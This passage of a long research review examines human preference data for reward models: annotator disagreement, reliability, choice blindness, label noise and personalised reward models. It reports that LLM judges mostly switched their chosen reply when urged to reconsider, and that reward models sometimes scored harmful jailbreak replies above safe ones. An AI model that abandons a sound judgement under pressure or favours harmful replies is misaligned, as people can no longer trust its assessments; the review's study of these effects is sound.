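where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's mean is 1 point higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, A wins 92% of the time. If both are 2, it wins 64% of the time. Another version gives each output a probability for every score on a fixed scale, like the reward model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*.

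Both versions can learn from ordinary preference pairs with one label each. An output with a wide spread sometimes beats much better outputs and sometimes loses to much worse ones, and the model can learn this pattern from many similar pairs.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, which they mixed without labelling which set each comparison came from. They then calculated the share of the variation in scores that came from differences between outputs rather than from the spread within each output's scores. For the normal version, this share was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the mixture, so the model had captured the conflict between the two sets of instructions.

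The method didn't make the model better at predicting which output people preferred. On helpfulness comparisons, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixture was 68.2% accurate, the normal version 68.4% and the fixed-scale version 66.2%. The benefit came from using the spread of scores to avoid risky outputs. The researchers tested each model on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The ordinary model scored the harmful reply above the safe one 25.1% of the time. The fixed-scale version did so 32.1% of the time when it used average scores, but only 13.4% when it used a score near the bottom of each output's range, which is low for replies that some annotators would strongly reject.

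Zhang and colleagues trained distributional models on every annotator's label. These models were better than standard ones at telling contested pairs from agreed ones, with an AUC 0.16 higher.

Like an evenly split vote, a wide spread doesn't show whether people are unsure or firmly divided. Comparisons alone also can't determine the size of the spread, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that the size can be determined by adding two coarse labels per output, one for whether it clears a low bar and one for whether it clears a high bar. If the bars are at 0 and 1, and outputs of a certain kind clear the low bar 84% of the time and the high bar 50% of the time, the mean must be 1 and the standard deviation about 1.

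The team reports better predictions and better trained policies on four datasets. The coarse labels came from ratings by other reward models or LLM judges, so the resulting spreads may partly reflect those models' scores and not only human disagreement. Annotators could instead provide the labels by marking each output as good, normal or bad.

### What a pooled score measures

Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that when people disagree, an ordinary pooled reward model ranks outputs by *Borda count*, provided annotators compare all the outputs equally often. An output's Borda count is its average share of the vote against each of the others, so it reflects how many people prefer the output but not how strongly they prefer it.

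Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. If 80% of its users come from well-off families, most will prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Answers that mention the grants lose the vote even if they only mildly annoy the majority and are extremely valuable to everyone else. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. This limit matters to a developer who trains a policy on the scores and hopes to make users better off, but not to one who only wants to forecast votes.

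### How many annotators an average needs

In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) estimated how many people must rate an output before their average rating becomes stable. They took 100 conversations, each with two possible replies, from PRISM, a collection of people's chats with language models. Some participants read the replies and others heard a synthetic voice speak them. About nine people in each group rated each reply from 1 to 100.

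The team measured reliability with an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between replies. For a single rater it was 0.241 for text and 0.312 for audio. If r is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of an average over k raters is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

| Raters averaged | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
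| 9 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 25 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Reliability below 0.5 is commonly called poor, and reliability above 0.75 good. Averaging three or four raters is enough to raise reliability above the poor range, and averaging about nine makes it good for audio and nearly good for text. If the ratings in *Artificial Hivemind* were about as reliable as these text ratings, noise in the 25-person averages would explain very little of why the models' correlations with those averages were only about 0.3.

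These figures apply to average ratings of single replies. Estimating how votes split on a pair takes more people, since even 25 leave a margin of about 20 percentage points either way when the split is close. (Some of the variation between raters may also be one person's inconsistency, which needs repeated judgements to measure.)

An LLM judge can help decide which comparisons need more human ratings. When GPT-4o gave two replies very different ratings, people also tended to agree with one another. One person's ratings favored the same reply as the whole panel's 76–78% of the time in those cases, compared with 49–52% when GPT-4o's ratings were closest. Broukhim and colleagues suggest using two raters where the gap is wide and three elsewhere. That may be enough to find the winner, but measuring how people split would take many more ratings on the close pairs.

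An average that is stable in one format may not hold in another. The average text and audio ratings favoured the same reply in only 53 of the 100 conversations, about as many as expected by chance, although they agreed more often when preferences were stronger.

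## Swapped and repeated judgements: how stable one annotator's preferences are

Each annotator in *Artificial Hivemind* judged a given pair only once, so we can't tell from the votes whether any one person would choose the same way again. A person who often contradicts their earlier choices is hard to predict, even with a good model of that person's preferences.

### Fifty annotators and 200 swaps

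In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, then secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave confident reasons for preferring a face they had rejected, an effect psychologists call *choice blindness*.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) looked for the same effect in preference annotation. Fifty workers recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of short replies from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness data. They saw the conversation with both replies side by side and clicked the one they preferred. On half of the trials, a new page then showed one reply under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. On four of these trials per worker, the page showed the reply the worker had rejected. The page had no A or B label and left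 out the other reply, so workers could notice the swap only by remembering their choice.

Workers objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 workers objected to none. Some probably noticed swaps without objecting, since nine of those 39 described the manipulation in a questionnaire at the end.

Wu had language models sort the 200 justifications by which reply they described, with manual checks.

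| Justification | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objects to the swap | 18 | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Describes the reply the worker had chosen | 69 | "It went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do" |
| Describes the swapped-in reply | 42 | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
| Too vague to tell | 71 | "Good response. I like it" |

In one of the 42 cases, a worker chose an explanation of how the planet Venus led to Lucifer being called the morning star. The justification page instead showed a reply that wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the worker praised it as specific and accurate.

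### What an unnoticed swap shows

Wu concludes that annotators' preferences depend on how the question is asked, and that developers are wrong to treat those preferences as stable. The swap experiment is weak evidence for this because each swap came after the worker had chosen. A worker can pick the better of two paragraphs for a good reason and forget the wording seconds later. The 91% is not an error rate for preference data, because an ordinary annotation system records the choice and doesn't swap the outputs afterwards.

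The justifications suggest that many of the first choices had reasons behind them. Of the 111 specific justifications that workers wrote after unnoticed swaps, 69 (62%) described the reply the worker had originally chosen, although only the other reply was on the screen. The remaining 42 described the reply on the screen, which is more worrying for developers who collect written reasons. People can evidently explain a choice they didn't make, so a written reason may describe the text in front of them rather than what decided the choice.

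Wu also points out that the workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, and suggests that many labels may be unstable. But people can disagree with each other even if each is perfectly consistent. In a single population, average self-consistency is at least as high as the rate at which different people agree.

Earlier choice-blindness research that Wu cites provides better evidence of instability. People who believed they had chosen a face they had rejected tended to favour it in later choices, and secretly reversing people's answers about politics shifted their voting intentions. Wu did not ask workers to judge the swapped pairs a second time, so the study did not test whether the same thing happens with chatbot replies.

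The experiment does show that developers can't rely on annotators to notice when their own choices have been recorded incorrectly. Wu gives an example of such an error, a scoring bug in the widely used preference dataset UltraFeedback that went unnoticed for months after release. Correcting the scores changed the preferred output in nearly half of the examples.

LLM judges did better, mainly because they could reread the conversation. Wu asked 15 models, released in 2024 and 2025, to choose a reply and explain why, then referred to the other reply as their choice. Nine models accepted the swap at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. When DeepSeek-R1 gave its choice without an explanation it could reread, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Openly urging the models to reconsider had a much larger effect. Although Wu described the original choice correctly in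 this test, the median model switched its choice 91.4% of the time. Developers can avoid both problems by asking an LLM judge once and recording its answer.

### Flipped labels and the reward margin

Wu then tested how wrong labels affect a reward model. Wu flipped the labels on a random share of the 160,800 training pairs in Bai and colleagues' data, then trained Bradley–Terry models of two sizes, 86 million and 2 billion parameters. The 8,552 test pairs kept their original labels.

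As Wu flipped more labels, accuracy fell slowly, but the *reward margin* (the average score difference between the preferred and rejected test outputs) fell much faster. It halved when Wu had flipped about 16.3% of the labels for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one.

The formula behind the models explains most of this. If people choose A with probability p, and a share c of the labels are flipped at random, the share of labels favouring A becomes

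p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c

As long as c is below one half, the more popular output still gets more labels, but by a smaller margin. The table shows the smaller model's loss of accuracy alongside what a perfectly fitted model would predict for a pair where 90% of people prefer the same output.

| Labels flipped | Loss of accuracy | Prediction for a 90% preference | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 90% | 2.20 |
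| 10% | 0.9 points | 82% | 1.52 |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 74% | 1.05 |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 66% | 0.66 |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 50% | 0 |

A shrinking margin is therefore what a sound model should produce when its labels get noisier. It becomes less confident but usually still picks the right output. Halving every score difference wouldn't change which answer best-of-N selection picks either, because that depends only on the order of the scores. (The larger model kept its margin longer than this calculation allows. With perfect fitting, the margin would halve by 25% at the latest.)

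With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller model changed which answer it scored higher in 11.3% of the test pairs. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. Wu also used the models for best-of-N selection and judged the selected answers with the model trained on unflipped labels. The improvement shrank as more labels were flipped and disappeared at 50%, where the labels contain no information about people's choices. The model trained with 50% flipped still gave its selected answers higher scores as N increased, partly because it tended to score longer answers higher.

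Wu argues that developers would miss such damage because they monitor accuracy, but this depends on clean test labels. A developer's test pairs usually come from the same source as the training pairs and contain the same kinds of error. The smaller model's fall to chance implies that it started at about 67%. If Wu had also flipped 30% of the test labels, its measured accuracy would have dropped to about 55%, a loss of 12 points instead of 4.5. The developer might blame the low figure on difficult pairs or differences in taste.

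In a final variation, Wu chose which 30% of the labels to flip according to their margins. Flipping the pairs with the largest margins left the reward signal largely intact, while flipping those with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it. Wu takes this as a warning, because the LLM judges had been most easily misled when their preferences were weak. But an annotator who guessed on every close pair would reverse only about half of them, whereas Wu reversed them all. The result also shows that the original labels on the close pairs must have contained real information, because reversing random labels would only have produced more random labels.

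### Four kinds of response

Survey researchers have long known that people will answer questions they have no opinion on. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many respondents' answers to the same policy question, asked months apart, were almost uncorrelated. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) use this research to divide annotators' responses into four kinds.

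| Kind of response | What the annotator is doing | How to recognise it | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answering only because the task requires an answer | Answers change when the same item returns | Leave out or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | Forming a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Answers change when only the wording changes | Ask more carefully and interpret cautiously |
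| Measurement artefact | Misreading the task, or understanding the question differently from other people | Illogical answers on clear cases, or groups that interpret an item differently | Fix the form or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | Reporting a real taste or value | Answers hold over time and across wordings, and fit the person's other views and behaviour | Train on it |

Repeating questions cannot reveal every artefact. One annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both will pass any consistency test, and their disagreement will look like a difference in taste. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews and statistical comparisons between groups to find these cases. But a consistent misreading is as useful as a preference to a developer who only wants to predict an annotator's next answer.

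One inexpensive check is to show annotators 5–8% of their items twice, with at least 20 other items in between. Repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. The recommended minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per person is enough to catch only the least consistent annotators, because someone who gives the same answer on 15 of 20 repeats could have a true consistency rate anywhere from about 53% to 89%.

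### Inconsistency in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues first looked for unstable answers in PRISM. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), participants rated each reply on a slider that recorded a number from 1 to 100 without showing it. Ghafouri's team found 136 pairs of similar items that the same person had rated at least 15 points apart. These were about a fifth of the similar pairs they examined. Only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical replies, and in 44 of those the same model had written both.

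The team classified the 44 as 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 artefacts and 1 genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100, which the team called a non-attitude. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The team called this a constructed preference because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

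Some of these cases may not be changes of mind. After the first turn of a conversation, PRISM participants rated two replies from one model to the same message, and a model sometimes produces the same reply twice. One of the 44 cases is a reply that mentions the user's investments, rated 100 and 50. The user probably saw both copies on one screen, since few people would have the same conversation about investing twice. PRISM scores cluster at 50, where the slider starts, so the user may have rated one copy and ignored the other.

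The classification also depended on whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a stable preference about the content. They thought this implausible for greetings and thanks, which helps explain why all 18 such cases were classified as non-attitudes. The team selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the 57% they called non-attitudes applies only to unstable answers. An appendix reports gaps of at least 15 points in 55% of 43,933 similar pairs, but many of these pairs are probably ratings of different replies to the same message, where a gap is simply a preference for one reply.

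### Inconsistency in PluriHarms

The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of seven pairs of similar prompts.

The researchers considered three of the prompt pairs equivalent in meaning. On those, people's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a similar request in different words. In the other four pairs, the researchers considered one prompt clearly more harmful, but 8% of the time people rated that prompt more than 15 points *less* harmful than its pair.

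Not all of this is individual instability, since the average ratings of the two reactor prompts also differed, at 80 and 65. When a group rates one version worse on average, people are probably reacting to something in the wording, such as the phrase "ignoring alarms", and may well react the same way next time. On a pair of harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, only 5% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart.

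Ghafouri and colleagues then estimated how unstable annotators affect the labels a developer would use. They calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator, which is how much that person's ratings varied among prompts on one theme, such as privacy, divided by how much they varied among randomly chosen prompts. In a simulation, they drew five annotators at a time and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful. They report that filtering out annotators with high ratios changed the majority label on 18.6% of prompts.

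That figure appears to combine two filters. According to the paper's appendix, 17 labels changed when the team kept only the more consistent half of the annotators, and 11 when it kept only the less consistent half. The total is 28 of 150 prompts, or 18.7%. If so, keeping only the more consistent annotators changed about 11% of the labels.

The ratio also doesn't measure whether people give the same rating when they judge a prompt again. Suppose one person rates five prompts about privacy at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because the prompts range from innocent to dangerous, while another rates all five at 90. The first person's ratings vary more and so look less consistent, but that person may have read the prompts more carefully. Prompts on the same theme often differ in harmfulness in this dataset, because Li and colleagues generated prompts at many levels of harm. They also drew 64% of the prompts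 from the middle of the range, where a slightly different group of annotators can easily produce a different majority.

Annotators with low ratios rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than those with high ratios. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable annotators are more permissive. Another possible explanation is that strict annotators put many ratings near 100, where there is little room to vary. Age, education, politics and personality explained almost none of the differences in the ratio, so a developer could not use them to screen annotators. The team leaves open whether filtering by the ratio would improve a reward model.

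### Whether a 75% tendency is a preference

In the formal version of the taxonomy, a person prefers one option, prefers the other or has no preference, and anyone with a preference gives the same answer almost every time. Random-utility models such as Bradley–Terry treat a choice as the result of stable scores plus noise, so they also allow for a less consistent preference. For example, a person might choose A over B 75% of the time, both now and a month later.

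That person gives the same answer on two occasions with probability 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%. Under the strict definition, more than a third of the repeats would count as evidence against a real preference. Yet the 75% tendency is real and useful, since it corresponds to a score difference of 1.1 and a reward model can learn it from enough judgements of similar pairs. This view is compatible with the political scientist John Zaller's theory of survey answers, which Ghafouri and colleagues use to explain constructed preferences. Zaller argues that people draw on whichever considerations come to mind when asked, and a person's usual mix can be stable even if single answers vary.

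A repeat rate of 62.5% is consistent with everyone having a 75% tendency, but it would also arise if a quarter of the judgements were completely firm and the rest were coin tosses. Asking a third time would not distinguish the two cases, because all three answers would match 43.75% of the time in both. With a fourth answer, all four would match 34% of the time if judgements were either firm or random, and 32% of the time if everyone shared the same tendency. Detecting a difference that small would take thousands of comparisons.

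Averaging removes random noise but not bias from how the question is presented. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings and picked the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. None of them mentioned position as a reason. If a developer always displayed one model's outputs on the right, collecting more votes would only make a false preference look more certain. Randomising the order fixes this, but the wording of instructions is harder to randomise. The random-utility reply doesn't help with wording, because wording may change the annotator's underlying tendency.

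### The same comparisons three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* directly tests whether people repeat their preferences. Participants compared answers with and without stored memories, rating either one as much better or slightly better, or both as about the same. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the comparisons again without seeing their earlier judgements.

| First judgement | Preferred the same answer again | Rate |
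|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Both together | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

A 68% repeat rate would mean that people chose their usual favourite 80% of the time, if that tendency were equally strong in everyone and nobody called a tie. The real tendency may be stronger, because some of the 24 people's mismatched answers may have been ties rather than reversals. It may also be weaker, because people who remembered their first answer after three days could have repeated it.

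Strong preferences seem more stable than slight ones, as one would expect, but with so few comparisons the 15-point gap could be due to chance. The true repeat rate for slight preferences could be anywhere from about 41% to 74%. Slight preferences might therefore be hardly more stable than random answers, because someone who answered at random and chose ties 18% of the time, the rate in the main dataset, would repeat a preference 41% of the time.

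Annotators are somewhat inconsistent even when they judge similarity, which depends less on taste than preference does. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two responses and later rated 24 of the pairs again in reverse order. They gave the same score to 16 pairs (67%) for overall similarity, 18 (75%) for form and 19 (79%) for meaning. Matching a score exactly is a stricter test than preferring the same response twice, so these rates probably reflect steadier judgement than similar rates for preferences would.

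Because slight preferences were less stable, the memory researchers tested their reward model only on comparisons where someone had called one answer much better. The model combines 12 features, including length, headings and the relevance of the memories, and it predicted held-out participants' choices 72.8% of the time. The researchers describe this as approaching the 73.9% repeat rate, but a model's accuracy can exceed that rate. Ignoring ties, the formula that converts self-consistency into a limit on accuracy puts that limit between 74% and 85% for a model that knows each person's tendencies perfectly. This range is also uncertain, because the repeat rate comes from only 46 comparisons and the true rate could be anywhere from 60% to 84%.

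## Personalised reward models: learning one person's taste from a few comparisons

A reward model trained on many people's pooled comparisons averages opposite tastes, so it can mispredict even people whose preferences are perfectly consistent. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one user who prefers formal replies and another who prefers casual ones. More comparisons from the same two users would not help the pooled model.

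Fitting a separate reward model to each person would capture individual taste, but nobody makes enough comparisons for this. Reward models represent an output as a list of numbers, often 4,096 of them, and each person's model would need a weight for every number. The common solution is to learn a few scores from everyone's comparisons, and to use each person's own comparisons only to learn how much weight to give each score.

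### A weighted sum of shared scores

Let φ₁ to φ_K be K *basis scores*, which the model gives to every output regardless of who is judging. Each person has K weights, and their score for an output is

personal score = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Kφ_K

The Bradley–Terry formula then works as before. If Δ₁ is A's first basis score minus B's, and so on,

P(this person prefers A to B) = σ(w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + w_KΔ_K)

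Suppose there are two basis scores, one for detail and one for friendliness. (Real basis scores are learned during fitting and may not match any quality we can name.) A new user starts with a weight of 0.5 on each, which suits the average person, and makes three comparisons.

| Comparison | Detail, chosen minus rejected | Friendliness, chosen minus rejected | Predicted chance of this choice before the update | After the update |
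|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | −1 | 62% | 94% |
| 2 | +1 | −2 | 38% | 84% |
| 3 | +1 | +1 | 73% | 76% |

The update is a single gradient step. Each comparison pushes the weights towards its own differences, in proportion to the probability the model had given to the answer the user rejected. With a step size of 0.5,

detail weight = 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.38 × 2 + 0.62 × 1 + 0.27 × 1) = 1.32

friendliness weight = 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.38 × (−1) + 0.62 × (−2) + 0.27 × 1) = −0.18

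In a new pair, A is 1 point more detailed and B is 1.5 points friendlier. The starting weights give a 44% chance that the person prefers A, and the new weights give 83%.

Three comparisons still don't show whether the user likes or dislikes friendliness. Any friendliness weight between −1 and +0.5 times the detail weight would predict all three choices correctly, a range that runs from disliking friendliness as much as they like detail to liking it half as much. A single different choice can also change the estimate substantially. If the user had made the second choice the other way, both weights would have been 0.82 and A's chance in the new pair would have been 40%, close to where it started. People reverse their choices often enough for this to matter.

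One response is to infer a probability distribution over a user's weights rather than a single set, as Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) do in *The Missing Coefficients*. In simulations, their 90% intervals contained the true weight 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. The simulated users followed the method's own assumptions, so these results show that the calculations are sound but don't test whether real tastes fit those assumptions.

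### Earlier methods

Four methods from 2024 and 2025 are the usual baselines. VPL converts a person's earlier comparisons into a short list of numbers, which the reward model takes as an extra input. PAL describes each person as a mixture of a few typical users. LoRe and PReF use the weighted sum directly. According to *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), PAL, LoRe and PReF all fit a person's numbers to that person's comparisons, by gradient descent or penalised logistic regression.

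LoRe requires the weights to be positive and add up to 1, so with a single basis score it must rank outputs in the same order for everyone. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested this on simulated users with conflicting tastes. With one basis score, LoRe was right 50.9% of the time, while a version that allowed negative weights was right 89.0% of the time. LoRe reached 88.8% with a second basis score that could point the opposite way.

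### Meta Reward Modeling

In the worked example, the result depended heavily on the starting weights. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, designed Meta Reward Modeling to learn starting weights that can be adapted to a person's taste with only a few comparisons. The method uses two basis scores, computed from the internal representations of a Skywork reward model.

Each round of training draws two people and splits each person's comparisons into a tenth for adaptation and nine-tenths for checking. For each person, the model takes one gradient step from the shared weights on the adaptation comparisons, as in the example above, then computes its loss on the checking comparisons using the adapted weights. It then adjusts the shared weights and the basis scores to lower the loss after adaptation. To adapt to a new person, the model takes one or a few gradient steps from the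 shared weights.

The training also gives more weight to people whose preferences the model still predicts badly. It multiplies each person's loss by σ((loss − τ) / 0.5), where τ is a threshold near the middle of the group's losses. Someone whose loss is 0.5 above the threshold gets a multiplier of 0.73, and someone whose loss is 0.5 below it gets 0.27.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on two collections of real judgements. They kept 1,287 people from PRISM, with about six conversations each, and 40 annotators from the Reddit summaries, with roughly 3,750 comparisons each. They divided the people in each collection into equal groups of *seen* and *unseen* users. Only seen users helped to train the model, but each unseen user supplied some comparisons for adaptation, so the unseen users were not strictly held-out annotators. On PRISM the model could use half of each person's data. On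 Reddit it had 100 or 150 comparisons from each seen user and 50 from each unseen one. They repeated everything with 20 random splits.

| Method | PRISM, unseen users | Reddit, unseen users (150 comparisons per seen user) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model, not retrained | 59.5% | 62.6% |
| Pooled Bradley–Terry model | 64.2% | 68.2% |
| VPL | 64.0% | 67.9% |
| PAL | 61.4% | 66.7% |
| LoRe | 63.1% | 68.8% |
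| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.9% | 69.5% |

Retraining on the pooled judgements gained about five points, and personalising added about one more. None of the three earlier methods in the table beat the pooled model on PRISM. Cai and colleagues' best figures are slightly higher, at 65.2% and 69.8%, but they come from a newer Skywork model than the one most of the competing methods used.

Much of the gain of about a point over the pooled model may come from a better shared score rather than from personalisation. Reducing the model to one basis score lowered accuracy only slightly, and using more than two made no noticeable difference. With one basis score, a personal weight can express differences in taste only by scaling the shared score or reversing its ranking. However, accuracy for unseen users rose steadily as they supplied more comparisons, which suggests that adapting to each person contributes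 something.

The Reddit annotators are also an odd group in which to look for personal taste, because Stiennon and colleagues had trained them to judge alike for a summarisation project. Their agreement ceiling is at least 72%, and no method in the table reached 72%.

Results for the users who are hardest to predict need similar care. On PRISM, the model averaged 37.9% accuracy, below chance, on the tenth of unseen users it predicted worst. But if its true accuracy were 65% for every user, and each user had 15 independent test pairs, luck alone would bring the average for the worst tenth down to about 43%. Giving extra weight to badly predicted users raised the model's accuracy on the worst tenth by only 0.7 points.

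### Inferring a distribution in one pass

Lee and colleagues' method, Variational Reward Factorization, adapts to a new user without gradient steps. A small network maps each of the user's comparisons to an estimate of their taste and a variance. The method then averages the estimates, giving the more certain ones more weight. If one comparison places the user at 1 on some dimension with variance 1, and another places them at 3 with variance 0.25, the combined estimate is 2.6 with variance 0.2.

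Each basis score also has a position and a variance in the same space, and the user's weights depend on how close the user is to each score. The combined variance always shrinks as comparisons accumulate, even if they conflict. Conflicting comparisons instead spread the weight across several basis scores, because the average falls between them.

The model predicts less confidently when the basis scores with substantial weight disagree. Suppose a user has equal weights on two of them, one favouring A by 3 points and the other favouring B by 1. The average difference is 1 point in A's favour, which would normally mean a 73% chance of choosing A. But the variance is 4, so the method divides the average difference by √(1 + 4π/8), or about 1.6. This lowers the prediction to 65%.

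On PRISM, this improved the predicted probabilities more than the accuracy. Accuracy rose from 60.1% for a pooled model to 61.8%, averaged over seen and unseen users, while log loss fell from 0.686 to 0.635. The pooled model was so overconfident that its log loss was barely better than the 0.693 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. Shrinking all its scores would probably have corrected part of that overconfidence without any knowledge of individual users.

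Once the language model has read the comparisons, the method estimates a user's weights in 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for PAL, LoRe and PReF.

### Learning from unlabelled responses

*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tries to make up for scarce comparisons by using a large pool of responses with no labels for that user. The model predicts which of these the user would like, then trains on its own predictions.

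Bradley–Terry scores aren't comparable across prompts. Suppose the chosen and rejected answers to one prompt score 101 and 100, and those to another score 1 and 0. Both pairs are ranked correctly, but a single response with a score of 50 could be good or bad. PerSPL adds a penalty that pulls the average of each pair towards zero, so both pairs move towards 0.5 and −0.5. It then fits a curve for each user that converts scores into the probability that the user would like a response. On the Reddit data, it labels a response "liked" if that probability is above 80% and "disliked" if it is below 20%, and ignores the rest. PerSPL then retrains the model from scratch with these labels and repeats the cycle.

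Training on unlabelled responses raised accuracy for seen users by 0.5 to 1.8 points with the penalty, but lowered it by 2.9 to 6.5 points without it. For unseen Reddit users, the complete method was 0 to 0.7 points more accurate than versions trained only on labelled comparisons. Gains this small are unsurprising, since the extra responses contain no new information about what the user likes.

### Real people and simulated users

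Developers often test personalised models on simulated users, which can supply unlimited comparisons. The next table separates those results from results on real people's choices. All figures are for unseen users.

| Method | Whose preferences | Pooled model | Personalised model | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Reward Modeling | PRISM participants | 64.2% | 64.9% | 0.7 |
| Meta Reward Modeling | Reddit summary annotators | 68.2% | 69.5% | 1.3 |
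| Variational Reward Factorization | PRISM participants | 60.2% | 61.6% | 1.4 |
| Variational Reward Factorization | Reddit summary annotators | 60.4% | 62.4% | 2.0 |
| PerSPL | Reddit summary annotators | 65.2% | 70.3% | 5.1 |
| PerSPL | Chatbot Arena visitors | 78.1% | 81.0% | 2.9 |
| Variational Reward Factorization | Simulated (PersonalLLM, very diverse) | 90.5% | 95.1% | 4.6 |
| PerSPL | Simulated (PersonalLLM, nearly uniform) | 89.0% | 95.5% | 6.5 |
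| PerSPL | Simulated (HelpSteer2) | 63.2% | 71.2% | 8.0 |

Gains are mostly larger on simulated users, partly because of how researchers construct those users. Each PersonalLLM user is a weighted mixture of ten existing reward models, and each HelpSteer2 user is a weighted mixture of five quality ratings. These users' tastes are weighted sums of shared scores, as most of these methods assume, and the users never contradict themselves. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) evaluates another personalised reward model on three benchmarks, all with constructed or simulated users.

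Tests on simulated users can also expose a failure. On the most diverse PersonalLLM users, PReF was right 94.4% of the time for users it had trained on but only 81.1% for new ones, well below the pooled model.

PerSPL's large gains on Reddit and HelpSteer2 are partly due to weak pooled models. On HelpSteer2, Xu and colleagues' pooled model was about four points less accurate than the Skywork model it was built on, so training had made it worse. On Reddit, their pooled model scored 65.2%, while Cai and colleagues' scored 68.2% using representations from an older Skywork model. PerSPL's advantage over that stronger pooled model would be about two points. Pooled accuracy on the Reddit data varies by nearly eight points across the three papers, far more than personalisation adds in any of them.

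The Chatbot Arena test avoids that problem, since the pooled model there did beat the original Skywork model, but the test is small. It covers 38 frequent visitors, half of them unseen, and 571 test comparisons. A difference of 2.9 points could easily change with a different 38 people.

### Whether the personal weights add anything

Eldagla and colleagues ran the most direct test of what personal weights contribute. They modelled each person's weights as a shared part plus a personal deviation, fitted both, then set every deviation to zero. Accuracy did not fall, which suggests that the deviations had not captured real tastes.

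One test of this used 200 people from Community Alignment, a collection of comparisons by 15,000 people in five countries. These 200 had made a median of 225 comparisons, far more than most PRISM participants. The fitted model was about three points more accurate than the original Skywork model, but removing the deviations changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. The result was the same for the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons, and results on PRISM were similar.

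Personal weights didn't help with new people either. For 60 unseen users, the shared weights alone were right 66.6% of the time. Adapting to each user lowered this to 65.4% with five comparisons and 66.1% with 50, because the model was mostly fitting noise with so little data.

The researchers tested whether the method could find personal tastes at all by building known differences between users into the data. On simulated users with conflicting preferences, personal weights reached 91% accuracy, compared with 52% for shared weights. The researchers also altered the representations of real PRISM answers so that two groups of users had opposite preferences along one direction. With only 15 comparisons per person, personal weights then reached 88% and shared weights 57%.

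These checks rule out a broken method, but they planted strong preferences in the form the method looks for. A real taste might be weaker, or might depend on the topic in a way that no fixed set of weights can express. Eldagla and colleagues accordingly limit their conclusion to what this method can recover from these representations. (Prolific's attempt to predict HUMAINE votes from a rater's past votes also failed, with a different kind of predictor.)

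The team also found an error in LoRe's public code. It stored each chosen answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a list, so the rejected answers had brackets and quotation marks around them in the model's input. A model could identify the preferred answer from the punctuation. Fixing this lowered accuracy from about 98% to about 59%. LoRe's developers told the team that the bug had affected their published results. It does not appear to have affected Cai and colleagues' figures for LoRe, which range from 63% to 69%.

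### Tests that supply the preference

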